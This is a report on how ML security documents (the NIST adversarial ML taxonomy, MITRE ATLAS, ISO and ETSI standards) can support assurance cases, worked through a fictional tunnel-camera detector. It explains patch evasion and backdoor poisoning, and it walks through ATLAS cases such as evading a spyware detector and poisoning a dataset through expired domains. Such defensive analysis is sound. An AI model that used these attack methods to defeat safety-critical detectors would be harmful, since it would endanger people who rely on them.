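# Machine learning robustness standards as templates for security assurance arguments

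## Assurance arguments, attacks on machine learning and the documents examined

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from example data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Attackers can exploit this by feeding the program misleading inputs or tampering with the examples. A developer who puts a learned component into a safety-critical product therefore has to persuade a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor that the component will withstand an attacker. The established way to do this is with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. Standards bodies and government agencies have published many documents about attacks on machine learning, from literature reviews to audit criteria. This report examines which of these documents supports which step of the developer's argument.

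In a fictional example, cameras watch a road tunnel, and a neural network (a machine learning model with layers of adjustable numerical weights) searches the images for stopped vehicles. When the network detects one, the system closes the tunnel to keep more traffic from driving towards the vehicle. One attacker fixes a printed patch to a vehicle and stops in the tunnel, hoping that the network will overlook the vehicle. Another contaminates the training images that an outside supplier delivers, so that the network learns to overlook certain vehicles.

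### How an assurance case fits together

A claim, in this setting, is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. An assurance case starts from one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and continues until each of the smallest rests on evidence. For the tunnel, a three-level fragment might look like this:

- Claim: the stopped-vehicle detector is acceptably secure against the attackers in the attacker model.
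  - Sub-claim: a printed patch on a vehicle does not prevent detection.
    - Evidence: results of trials with printed patches in front of the tunnel's cameras.
  - Sub-claim: contaminated training images have not changed what the network detects.
    - Evidence: records of where the images came from, and results of an inspection of the data and the trained network.

The attacker model states the goals, knowledge, access and abilities of the attacker against whom the developer makes the claim. Without it, the top-level claim means very little. Mohamad (2023) points out in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* that people can read "acceptably secure" in different ways, so the case has to supply the context that sets the required level. Regulation usually determines that level in safety-critical industries, though companies may also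 have their own definitions.

Engineers often draw such fragments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York created in the early 1990s. Its reference document is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), available free from a British association of safety engineers. A rectangle, called a goal, states a claim. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence, such as the report of the patch trials. Engineers can place a parallelogram, called a strategy, between a claim and its sub-claims to describe the reasoning that connects them. In the fragment above, it would read "argue over each attack that the threat analysis identified".

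Of the remaining shapes, a context element holds information that limits the claim, here the attacker model and the lighting and camera positions in the tunnel. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, for example that nobody can reach the computers that run the network. A justification explains why the author thinks a claim or strategy is acceptable. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

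An author who links two sub-claims to a parent claim with solid arrows asserts that the parent is true if both sub-claims are. In the tunnel fragment, the author therefore asserts that printed patches and contaminated images are the only attacks that matter. If the same attacker could also dazzle a camera with a strong lamp, both sub-claims might be true and the top claim false. The lamp is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition that includes any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence.

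The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and leaves the reader to decide whether the support is adequate. The notation lays out an argument so that its weak steps are easier to find. It also lets engineers store argument patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks to fill in for a particular system. The international standard on the structure of assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2022), lists GSN alongside other notations.

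### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output, without changing the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of researchers who evaded a road-sign recognition network by sticking black and white stickers on signs. Finding such an input is commonly an optimisation problem. Given a model *f* and an image *x* that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a change *d*, within some limit, such that *f*(*x* + *d*) differs from *f*(*x*).

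Attacks on digital images are often limited to changes small enough that a person sees nothing unusual. With a printed patch, the attacker can choose any colours but controls only the area the patch covers, and the pattern must keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change. Vassilev and colleagues add that detectors, which locate objects within a scene, are harder to evade than classifiers, which label a whole image, because the attack must succeed in many candidate regions at different scales. The tunnel network is a detector, which makes a patch attack on it harder, but researchers have carried out patch attacks on detectors.

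A poisoning attack tampers with training data or a pre-trained model so that the resulting model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2017, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The network learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified any image containing the patch. Specialists call this a backdoor. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, likens evasion to an optical illusion for the algorithm and poisoning to conditioning it.

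In the tunnel, either attack could prevent an alarm when a stopped vehicle has a printed pattern on it, but the evidence needed against each is different. Testing the finished network with patches that engineers have designed against it reveals little about a backdoor whose trigger they do not know. Ordinary accuracy figures tend to reveal poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, but they help little with a backdoor, which affects only inputs that carry the trigger. The developer therefore needs both branches of the fragment, each supported by its own evidence.

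Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; one might know the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can train a substitute model and design a white-box attack on it, which often works on the real target too. The assumption that the network's details will stay secret is therefore weaker support than it first appears, even in the tunnel, where nobody outside can send the network thousands of trial images.

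### Why a claim about attackers is harder to support

Safety engineers have long used assurance cases, usually to address faults and accidents. Carmakers already write safety cases under ISO 26262, and a newer standard, ISO/SAE 21434, requires security cases. Mohamad sees an opportunity to apply knowledge from safety to security, but cautions that anyone doing so must account for the differences between the two.

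The main difference is that an attacker chooses the inputs. For a claim about random failures, suppose the tunnel's developer collects images of 30,000 stopped vehicles, independent of one another and typical of the tunnel's traffic, and the network detects every one. With no failures in *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The developer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses no more than about one vehicle in 10,000, which is respectable evidence for a safety claim.

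Ordinary traffic footage provides almost no evidence of security against the patch attacker, who searches for a pattern that works rather than drawing a vehicle at random from the traffic, and can reprint that pattern for every later attempt. The safety claim concerns an average over expected conditions, whereas the security claim has to hold for every patch the attacker could produce. A single counterexample therefore defeats the security claim, and no amount of ordinary footage can rule one out.

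Attackers also adapt to defences, so if the developer adds a filter that spots suspicious patches, a competent attacker will look for a patch that passes the filter and still fools the network. Research on evasion gives little reason to expect such defences to last. Vassilev and colleagues describe one pair of researchers who bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another group that circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each. Many of the failed defences had done well in their own evaluations, but against relatively weak attackers. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want people who propose a defence to try hard to break it themselves, and they assume that a white-box attacker knows the defence.

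"The network passed the patch trials" is therefore incomplete evidence for the sub-claim about patches. An assessor will want to know who designed the patches, whether the designers knew the network and its filter, and how long they tried. Patches copied from an old research paper support a much narrower claim than patches that a skilled team optimised against this network. A better attack published next year would also be a defeater for a claim that nobody could fault today. One way to keep the claim supportable is to limit it to attackers of a certain strength. Security evaluators set this limit using attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs.

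### What kind of document each one is

How strongly a document can support an assurance argument depends partly on its type. Technical reports from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) inform readers, often with survey data or an account of the state of the art, but set no requirements. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is one such report and gives background on existing assessment methods. A developer can cite it to justify a choice of test but cannot sensibly claim to comply with it. An International Standard ranks higher but may not set rules either, since ISO also uses that label for guidelines and test methods.

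ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has a similar hierarchy of documents. According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, a Group Report contains only informative material. A Technical Specification contains requirements that people need quickly, and the committee that drafted it also approves it. A European Standard needs the approval of the national standards organisations. ETSI issued its baseline security requirements for AI as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* dates the European Standard's release to December 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced it the following month.

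Specifications and standards of this sort consist of provisions, which are single numbered requirements or recommendations. ETSI quotes the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard, under which compliance is not mandatory. Even a requirement binds only a developer who claims to meet the standard, or whose contract or national law demands it.

Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. They bring a presumption of conformity, which means that a product meeting the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. The draft prEN 18282, written with the EU's AI Act in mind, is a candidate for this status. EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not have it. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists "None" under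 directives or regulations.

A criteria catalogue is meant for auditors. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published one for AI cloud services, the AIC4, and an independent auditor examines a provider against its criteria and reports the result. Taxonomies and knowledge bases describe attacks but do not set pass-or-fail criteria. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary and has no legal force. They decline to recommend how much risk is tolerable because that depends on the application. They describe ATLAS, from the US non-profit organisation MITRE, as a knowledge base and draw on it for attacks that researchers have demonstrated on commercial products.

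| Document | Issuer | Date | Type | Is the text free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 E2025, by Vassilev and colleagues | NIST | March 2025 | Taxonomy | Yes |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Updated continually | Knowledge base | Yes |
| TR 24029-1 | ISO/IEC | March 2021 | Technical report | No (158 to 160 Swiss francs) |
| 24029-2 | ISO/IEC | 2023 | International Standard | No |
| Group Reports on securing AI | ETSI | From 2020 | Informative reports | Yes |
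| TS 104 223 | ETSI | April 2025 | Technical Specification | Yes |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | December 2025 | European Standard | Yes |
| AIC4 | BSI | 2021 | Criteria catalogue | Yes |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | In draft | Draft European Standard | No |

Price limits who can check the argument. An assessor who wants to challenge a step that rests on ISO/IEC 24029-2 has to buy the text first, and a member of the public who uses the tunnel will probably never see it.

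### Three questions for each document

A document's type determines its formal standing but not how a developer can use it in an argument. To work that out, a developer can ask the same three questions about each document: what claim it states or implies, what evidence the developer has after following it, and what the developer must still supply.

The questions can be applied to two management standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO 9001 for quality. Many suppliers hold certificates for both. The claim is that the organisation runs its processes in a certain way, and the evidence is the certificate and the audit records behind it. But Bezombes and colleagues stress that compliance with these standards is "at organisation level, not at system level", and that choosing suitable security measures requires an analysis of the particular system. For the tunnel, the image supplier's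 ISO 9001 certificate could partly support the sub-claim about contaminated images, because quality management includes control over data, but it has no bearing on the printed patch. The developer would still have to supply the attacker model, the patch trials and a reason to believe that the supplier's controls would catch deliberate tampering as well as mistakes.

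## The NIST taxonomy as a source of threat claims

A developer who writes the tunnel's attacker model from memory will include the attacks that colleagues know about, and an assessor can't easily find the ones they forgot. NIST's free taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025 by Vassilev and colleagues, is a more systematic starting point. It sorts attacks on machine learning into numbered classes, so a developer can claim to have considered every class on a published list. The strength of that claim depends partly on how the authors compiled the list.

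The NIST taxonomy draws on a literature review, conversations with experts, the authors' own research and public comments on a draft. Its 449 references cover a small part of the field. The authors counted more than 11,354 papers on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024, and they say they did not attempt an exhaustive survey. They aimed to cover the most widely studied attacks that currently work, so a crude attack that interests few academics is less likely to be included than an elegant one, even if it works well in practice.

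### The axes of an attacker model

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along five axes: the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which assigns a category or a number to an input, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The values on the other four axes depend partly on the type of system.

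| Axis | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training; deployment | Training (including later fine-tuning); deployment |
| Goal | Availability breakdown; integrity violation; privacy compromise | The same three, and misuse enablement |
| Capabilities | Training data control; model control; testing data control; label limit; source code control; query access | Training data control; model control; resource control; query access |
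| Knowledge | White-box; grey-box; black-box | White-box; grey-box; black-box |

In the NIST taxonomy, "testing data" includes whatever the model receives after deployment. "Label limit" is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels on training examples. "Resource control" is the ability to change documents or web pages that a generative model reads while it runs, and "misuse enablement" means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has imposed.

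The printed patch is fairly easy to classify. The tunnel network is predictive AI, and the attack comes at the deployment stage. The attacker's goal is an integrity violation, because they want a wrong output. The attacker needs testing data control, but only a weak form of it, because they control a printed surface and have no access to the pixels. The capability axis has no value for this weaker form, so the developer has to describe it in the attacker model.

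The developer still has to choose how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. White-box is the cautious option. Black-box evasion, which the index lists separately (NISTAML.025, against NISTAML.022 for evasion in general), relies on query access. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In the tunnel, each query would mean stopping a vehicle and watching whether the tunnel closes, so somebody would notice well before 1,000 queries. But an attacker can avoid this problem by developing the attack on a substitute network, so the query count alone does not rule out black-box attackers.

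The contaminated images are a training-stage attack, and the attacker has training data control. Whether the attacker also controls the labels depends on how the developer buys data. If the supplier delivers labeled images, the attacker can mark a stopped vehicle as empty road. If the developer's own staff add the labels, the label limit applies and the attacker needs a "clean-label" attack, which typically requires more poisoned samples.

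The goal also needs care. An attacker who wants to make the whole network useless is after an availability breakdown, whereas one who wants it to overlook certain vehicles is after an integrity violation. "Certain vehicles" could then mean several things:

- Vehicles carrying a trigger, such as a particular sticker. This is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023, or NISTAML.021 with clean labels). The attacker must also put the trigger on a vehicle later, and according to Vassilev and colleagues backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data.
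- A few vehicles that the attacker selected in advance. This is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), which needs no trigger.
- A whole kind of vehicle, such as white vans. Researchers call this subpopulation poisoning, and the taxonomy treats it as a form of targeted poisoning.

An inspection that searches the network for a hidden trigger is evidence against the first of these only.

Once the placements are settled, the developer can write the attacker model in the taxonomy's vocabulary. For the patch, it might read: "The attacker wants the deployed detector to miss a stopped vehicle (integrity violation), can attach a printed pattern of up to one square metre to that vehicle (testing data control), cannot submit images to the network (no query access), and knows its architecture, weights and defences (white-box)." For the images, it might read: "The attacker wants the detector to miss vehicles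 carrying a trigger (integrity violation), can alter up to 1 per cent of the supplier's images but not their labels (training data control with label limit), and can later attach the trigger to a vehicle (testing data control)." The second version should also state what the attacker knows about the training process. The square metre and the 1 per cent are the developer's own figures and need separate justification, because the taxonomy contains no such quantities.

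The goal axis describes what happens to the model and leaves the developer to work out the harm in the tunnel. A pattern that makes the network report a stopped vehicle on an empty road would close the tunnel. For drivers that is a loss of availability, but the taxonomy classifies it as an integrity violation because the model has produced a wrong output on demand. A developer who looks only under "availability" for ways to force a closure would miss this attack.

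### Editions and companion documents

The 2023 edition, which NIST released in January 2024, already had much the same axes, so an attacker model based on it should need little rewriting. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues added an index of numbered attacks, which is probably the most useful addition for anyone writing an assurance case. They also added sections on evasion and poisoning in the real world, on how to evaluate mitigations, and on risk management. The section on generative AI changed more. It now covers agents (systems in which a model takes actions as well as producing text) and no longer has a section on deserialization, a conventional software flaw in the loading of model files.

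Anyone who copies the numbers should check the errata first. Since June 2025, the web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins, to be corrected in a future revision.

NIST planned annual updates when it released the 2025 edition, but the next one has taken longer. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues issued an initial public draft under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems and announces a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI", after an executive order of September 2026 required US departments and agencies to use the new term. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version. The tunnel's developer should name that edition by date in a context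 element, so that a new edition prompts a review of the argument.

The attack numbers have begun to appear in other NIST work. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, such as access restrictions and monitoring, and an "overlay" is a selection of those controls adapted to a particular kind of system. In an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) pairs controls with the attacks they address. One control paired with evasion concerns quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for resilience against known attack types. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that falls short of these metrics, but each organisation chooses its own. NIST also assumes a system of "moderate" security impact, which may be too low for one that protects people in a tunnel.

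NIST planned drafts of the overlay and of a volume on its methodology for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, but in October 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline. NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so following an overlay will be voluntary. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), relates AI to NIST's broader cybersecurity framework.

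### Mitigations and their limits

Besides making threat claims for the tunnel, the developer has to argue that something stops each threat. Vassilev and colleagues consider three kinds of defence against evasion resilient enough to be promising.

Adversarial training means attacking the network during training and adding the successful attack images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Stronger attacks produce a more resilient network. The repeated attacks require a lot of computation, and the network usually becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

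Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer on a single image *x* with its most common answer over many noisy copies of *x*. If *f* is the original classifier and *e* is random Gaussian noise, the smoothed classifier returns the class *c* for which the probability that *f*(*x* + *e*) = *c* is highest. A small change to *x* barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot flip a clear majority. This mathematically guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for changes up to a certain size, measured by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values).

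The ℓ2 norm suits faint changes across a whole image better than patches. A colour image of one million pixels has three values per pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels that changes each of its values by 0.5 gives 0.5 × √30,000, or about 87. The patch covers only 1 per cent of the image, yet the developer would need a guarantee for a change five times as large. The method also certifies only some of the test images. In addition, the tunnel's developer would have to extend a guarantee for classifiers to a detector.

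The third defence is formal verification, which mathematically proves how a network behaves over a range of inputs. Vassilev and colleagues see potential in it but note that it takes a lot of computing power, is hard to apply to large networks and supports only a limited set of operations. The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover these proofs more fully.

Data sanitisation, the obvious defence against poisoning, tries to remove poisoned examples before training. It relies on those examples looking different from the rest. An early method adds each example in turn and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. This may catch an attempt to ruin the network but, like other accuracy checks, tends to miss a backdoor. Other methods look for outliers or clusters in the network's internal representation of the images. They work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than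 when a stealthy attacker alters little.

Developers can also inspect the finished network. Some techniques are designed to reconstruct the trigger, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, and researchers have built triggers that move around the image or vary with its content. Vassilev and colleagues cite the more basic difficulty that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If every lorry from one haulier in the supplier's images carries the same logo, developers cannot tell from the data alone whether the link between logo and label is accidental or deliberate. Anyone who cites a clean inspection as evidence should therefore record its assumptions in an assumption element next to the claim.

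Cryptographic hashes, which the supplier publishes and the developer checks on delivery, show only that nobody altered the images in transit. They do not detect images that an attacker contaminated before the supplier computed the hashes.

These defences can also weaken other parts of the tunnel's case. Vassilev and colleagues describe trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, robustness and fairness, robustness and explainability, and privacy and fairness, and they recommend measuring such properties together. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy matters most here. Suppose that network A misses 1 in 10,000 ordinary stopped vehicles and 40 of 100 patched ones, while network B, after adversarial training, misses 3 in 10,000 and 10 of 100. Neither is better on both counts, so the choice depends on how often attacks are likely to occur and how bad each kind of miss would be. If the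 security claim cites B's patch trials while the safety claim cites A's accuracy, both pieces of evidence can be sound, but neither network achieved both results.

The individual limits reflect a general lack of guarantees. Much of modern cryptography rests on proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues say that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences were adopted because they appeared to work in practice. Published results are hard to compare because researchers test under different assumptions. There are also impossibility results, such as the finding that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, which counts against relying on a filter for suspicious patches. NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness in mathematics to AI, and cited it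 as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security. An assurance case that the developer signs once and files away fits badly with that advice.

Testing is still useful. Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing before deployment can close off many routes and make an attack harder than would-be attackers are able or willing to manage. This is a reason to limit the tunnel's claim by attack potential.

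### What a complete list can and cannot support

The taxonomy best supports the modest claim that "the threat analysis has considered every attack class for predictive AI in NIST AI 100-2 E2025." The evidence would be a table that an assessor can check in an afternoon, with one row per numbered class giving either the sub-claim that addresses it or a reason for leaving it out.

The index for predictive AI has 16 entries but 15 different numbers, since clean-label poisoning appears under two goals. Four entries concern privacy. The developer might exclude membership inference, which reveals whether a particular image was in the training set, because that knowledge does not by itself hide a stopped vehicle. Model extraction is harder to exclude, since a stolen copy of the network gives a black-box attacker nearly the same access as a white-box one. Energy-latency attacks slow a model down or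 make it use more power, so a crafted scene might delay an alarm. Supply-chain model poisoning is also relevant, because the fragment of the case so far covers contaminated images but not a contaminated starting network. Researchers have built backdoors that survive further training of a network's last few layers, and many developers begin with a pre-trained network from elsewhere. If the tunnel's developer started with one, the case needs another branch.

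Covering the list is not enough for the developer to claim above the table that "the threat analysis has considered every relevant attack." That claim also needs the premise that every relevant attack belongs to some class on the list. Vassilev and colleagues do not offer that premise, and they call their taxonomy a starting point.

A complete list of published attacks can still omit attacks that researchers have not yet described. Researchers published the first backdoor poisoning attack in 2017, so if the developer had written the case in 2016 using every attack then in the literature, the table would not have included backdoor poisoning. The network could have contained a backdoor even though the table had no empty rows.

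Other omissions are deliberate. The glossary defines adversarial machine learning as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems, and the NIST report leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Dazzling a camera with the strong lamp exploits the optics, so it arguably falls outside the list, and cutting the camera's cable certainly does. Either attack can stop the tunnel from closing. A row can also look complete when the developer has dealt with only part of the class. "Evasion" covers a printed patch, a projected pattern and a mirror, for example, but a developer may have tested only patches.

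A threat's inclusion in the taxonomy also doesn't show that it is likely. The taxonomy has no axis for likelihood, and in the 2023 edition Vassilev and colleagues put quantifying likelihoods outside its scope. The real incidents they cite in the 2025 edition suggest that the attacks of most academic interest are not always the most likely. In one case, researchers looked at 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. By analogy, the tunnel's developer should probably worry about a tarpaulin over the back of a lorry at least as much as about a carefully computed patch. The reported poisoning cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's spam filter, which both kept learning from what the public sent them. A tunnel network that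 the developer trains once is less exposed, but retraining it on footage from the tunnel would give passing drivers some influence over its training data. MITRE's ATLAS records attacks seen and demonstrated, so it is a better source on which attacks people have carried out.

The taxonomy's account of mitigations has a similar limit. A developer can cite it in a justification element to explain the choice of adversarial training, but only the developer's own trials can show whether the training works on this network with these cameras.

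A defender of the list could fairly reply that no method of threat analysis can prove completeness, so the list should be compared with an analysis that follows no shared list. If such an analysis doesn't mention targeted poisoning, an assessor cannot tell whether the developer judged it irrelevant or had never heard of it. With a numbered list, anyone can see that a row is missing, even if they know less about machine learning than the developer.

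NIST's own outline works through eleven controls in detail and gives attack numbers for each. Checking those numbers against the index shows that NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning, is missing. NIST says that its selection of controls is incomplete, so the omission is not a serious failing, and the outline also includes a proposed control on provenance that NIST has yet to work out. But backdoor poisoning is the class that matters most for the tunnel's image supplier, and without the numbers a reader could easily have missed its absence.

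The reply addresses the risk of forgetting a listed attack, but not the risk from attacks that are unpublished or outside the taxonomy's scope. A full table may even discourage people from looking for those. It is sensible to keep the claim modestly worded and to record "an attack outside the list" as an open defeater beside it. The developer can address that defeater with measures that work without identifying the attack, such as a radar that detects stopped vehicles without the cameras, or an operator who watches the screens.

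## MITRE ATLAS as a record of attacks seen and demonstrated

The NIST taxonomy gives the tunnel's developer a list of attacks but little indication of which ones people carry out. ATLAS, MITRE's free knowledge base, partly fills that gap by linking attack methods to cases in which somebody used them. It began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the matrix as joint work with MITRE for security analysts, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. MITRE opened the ATLAS website in June 2021.

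### How MITRE breaks down an attack

ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave in conventional computer systems. A tactic is a goal of the attacker, such as gaining initial access to the system. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. Mitigations are countermeasures that MITRE links to techniques. A case study describes one attack as a sequence of steps, each labelled with a technique and a tactic.

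Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, has 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or crafting misleading inputs. AI Model Access covers any way of reaching the model, from full knowledge of its internals to presence where its sensors collect data. An attacker who controls only a printed surface fits easily under AI Model Access, although NIST's capability axis had no exact value for that attacker.

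The first case study in the file shows the format. Researchers set out to get spyware traffic past a detector based on machine learning.

| Tactic | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Found a published paper on a similar detector and treated its method as representative |
| Resource Development | Acquired headers from about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious web messages |
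| AI Attack Staging | Trained a substitute model on them, which caught about 99 per cent of the malicious traffic |
| AI Attack Staging | Removed header fields that spyware does not typically need |
| AI Attack Staging | Queried the model with the altered messages and adjusted them until they evaded it |
| Defense Evasion | Sent the altered messages past the detector, which rated them harmless with over 80 per cent confidence |

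Only the last step, and possibly the one before it, involved the real detector. Someone planning a patch attack on the tunnel could do the same with a paper on vehicle detection and a public set of traffic images. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this staging offline, which makes it hard to mitigate. The developer can't stop anyone reading papers, so most of the defences have to work at the moment the vehicle stops in the tunnel.

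ATLAS also covers some attacks that the NIST taxonomy leaves out. Its Physical Countermeasures sub-technique includes patterns printed on stickers or T-shirts, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs that degrade a sensor. This covers dazzling a camera with a strong lamp, which arguably falls outside NIST's scope. MITRE also warns that an attacker can alter labels at an outside labelling service, so a developer who assumes that the attacker cannot touch the labels should check that no contractor produces them.

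### Versions and growth

| | June 2021 | September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 (July) |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 (May) |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 68 (July) |

MITRE (2021) published the 2021 figures when it launched the site. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the counts for data version 5.0.0, which also had 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations. The latest count is from the May 2026 release, which lists 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026).

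MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, and the names of techniques change between versions. Between May and the end of July 2026, it renamed "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning" and moved the publication of poisoned datasets to a sub-technique under a new heading. An assurance case that cites ATLAS without a version number will soon be hard to check.

### Maturity levels and likelihood

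Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has labelled each technique with the level of evidence behind its use:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red team exercise (an attack staged to test defences) or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

In the July 2026 file, Evade AI Model and Training Data Poisoning are both Realized, while Physical Countermeasures is Demonstrated. "Realized" means that at least one attacker has used the technique, which is enough to refute an assumption such as "only academics attack neural networks". It doesn't show how often the technique is used, because a technique that one group used in 2016 gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. The labels are therefore not a scale of high, medium and low likelihood,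 and NIST offers no likelihoods to use instead.

The labels also apply to whole techniques, some of which are broad. Evade AI Model includes deepfakes that fool a face check, so a developer can't learn anything specific about patches from its label. Acquire Infrastructure is labeled Realized, but its sub-technique Physical Countermeasures is not, so a developer who quoted the parent's label would overstate the evidence. It would be just as wrong to quote "Demonstrated" to argue that patch attacks are unlikely, because the label could change the day after somebody reported an incident, without any change in what attackers can do.

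### An evasion case and a poisoning case

One evasion case concerns the phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues also discuss. Phishing sites imitate a real company's pages to steal passwords. Unknown attackers edited company logos by hand so that image classifiers would not recognise them. They targeted a commercial product that automatically blocks or allows pages using a score from several classifiers, including one for visual similarity to known brands and one for input forms. The edited logos fooled the visual-similarity classifier, but other components of the product flagged the pages. Norton Research Group reported the case, which dates from December 2022, and MITRE labels it an incident.

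This was a real use of evasion, and it failed against the system as a whole. That is some reason to give the tunnel a second detector that works differently, such as the radar. The evidence is limited because the researchers looked for examples among pages that the product had marked as uncertain. A page that fooled every component would probably have received a clean score, so their search would have missed it.

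The ATLAS entry closest to the printed patch is a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own red team physically attacked a commercial face identification service, aiming to make it mistake one person for another. The team combined this with ordinary intrusion methods, such as finding valid accounts and executing code through the service's programming interface. The tunnel attacker has no account and no access to such an interface. The exercise is therefore good evidence that physical attacks on commercial products are worth taking seriously, but weaker evidence about what a patch alone could do in the tunnel.

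MITRE's best-known poisoning incident is Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to send it abusive tweets, and it began to use similar language towards other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch and apologised. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the MITRE entry, breaks the attack into four steps, under tactics that include Initial Access and Persistence. Persistence also fits contaminated training images because, as MITRE points out, a model can keep behaviour learned from poisoned data even after the data is removed. If the tunnel's developer found contaminated images, deleting them would not repair a network already trained on them.

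Tay is otherwise a poor model for the image supplier, because the attack was public and conspicuous and needed a system that learned from strangers while in use. An incident described in an entry that PromptRiskDB reproduces comes closer. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool to generate mutant copies and had submitted many of them to a popular virus-sharing platform. Some copies would not run but still counted as members of the family, and anyone training a detector on the platform's files could have included them in the training data.

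An exercise from 2024 bears more directly on images bought from outside. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the training team downloads the contents later. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions found that some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the content. For each of ten popular datasets, enough domains were for sale to carry out a poisoning attack. If the tunnel's supplier gathers images in this way, the images it inspected may differ from those the developer receives. Hashes that the supplier records at inspection would expose such a swap.

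### What the incident count can't show

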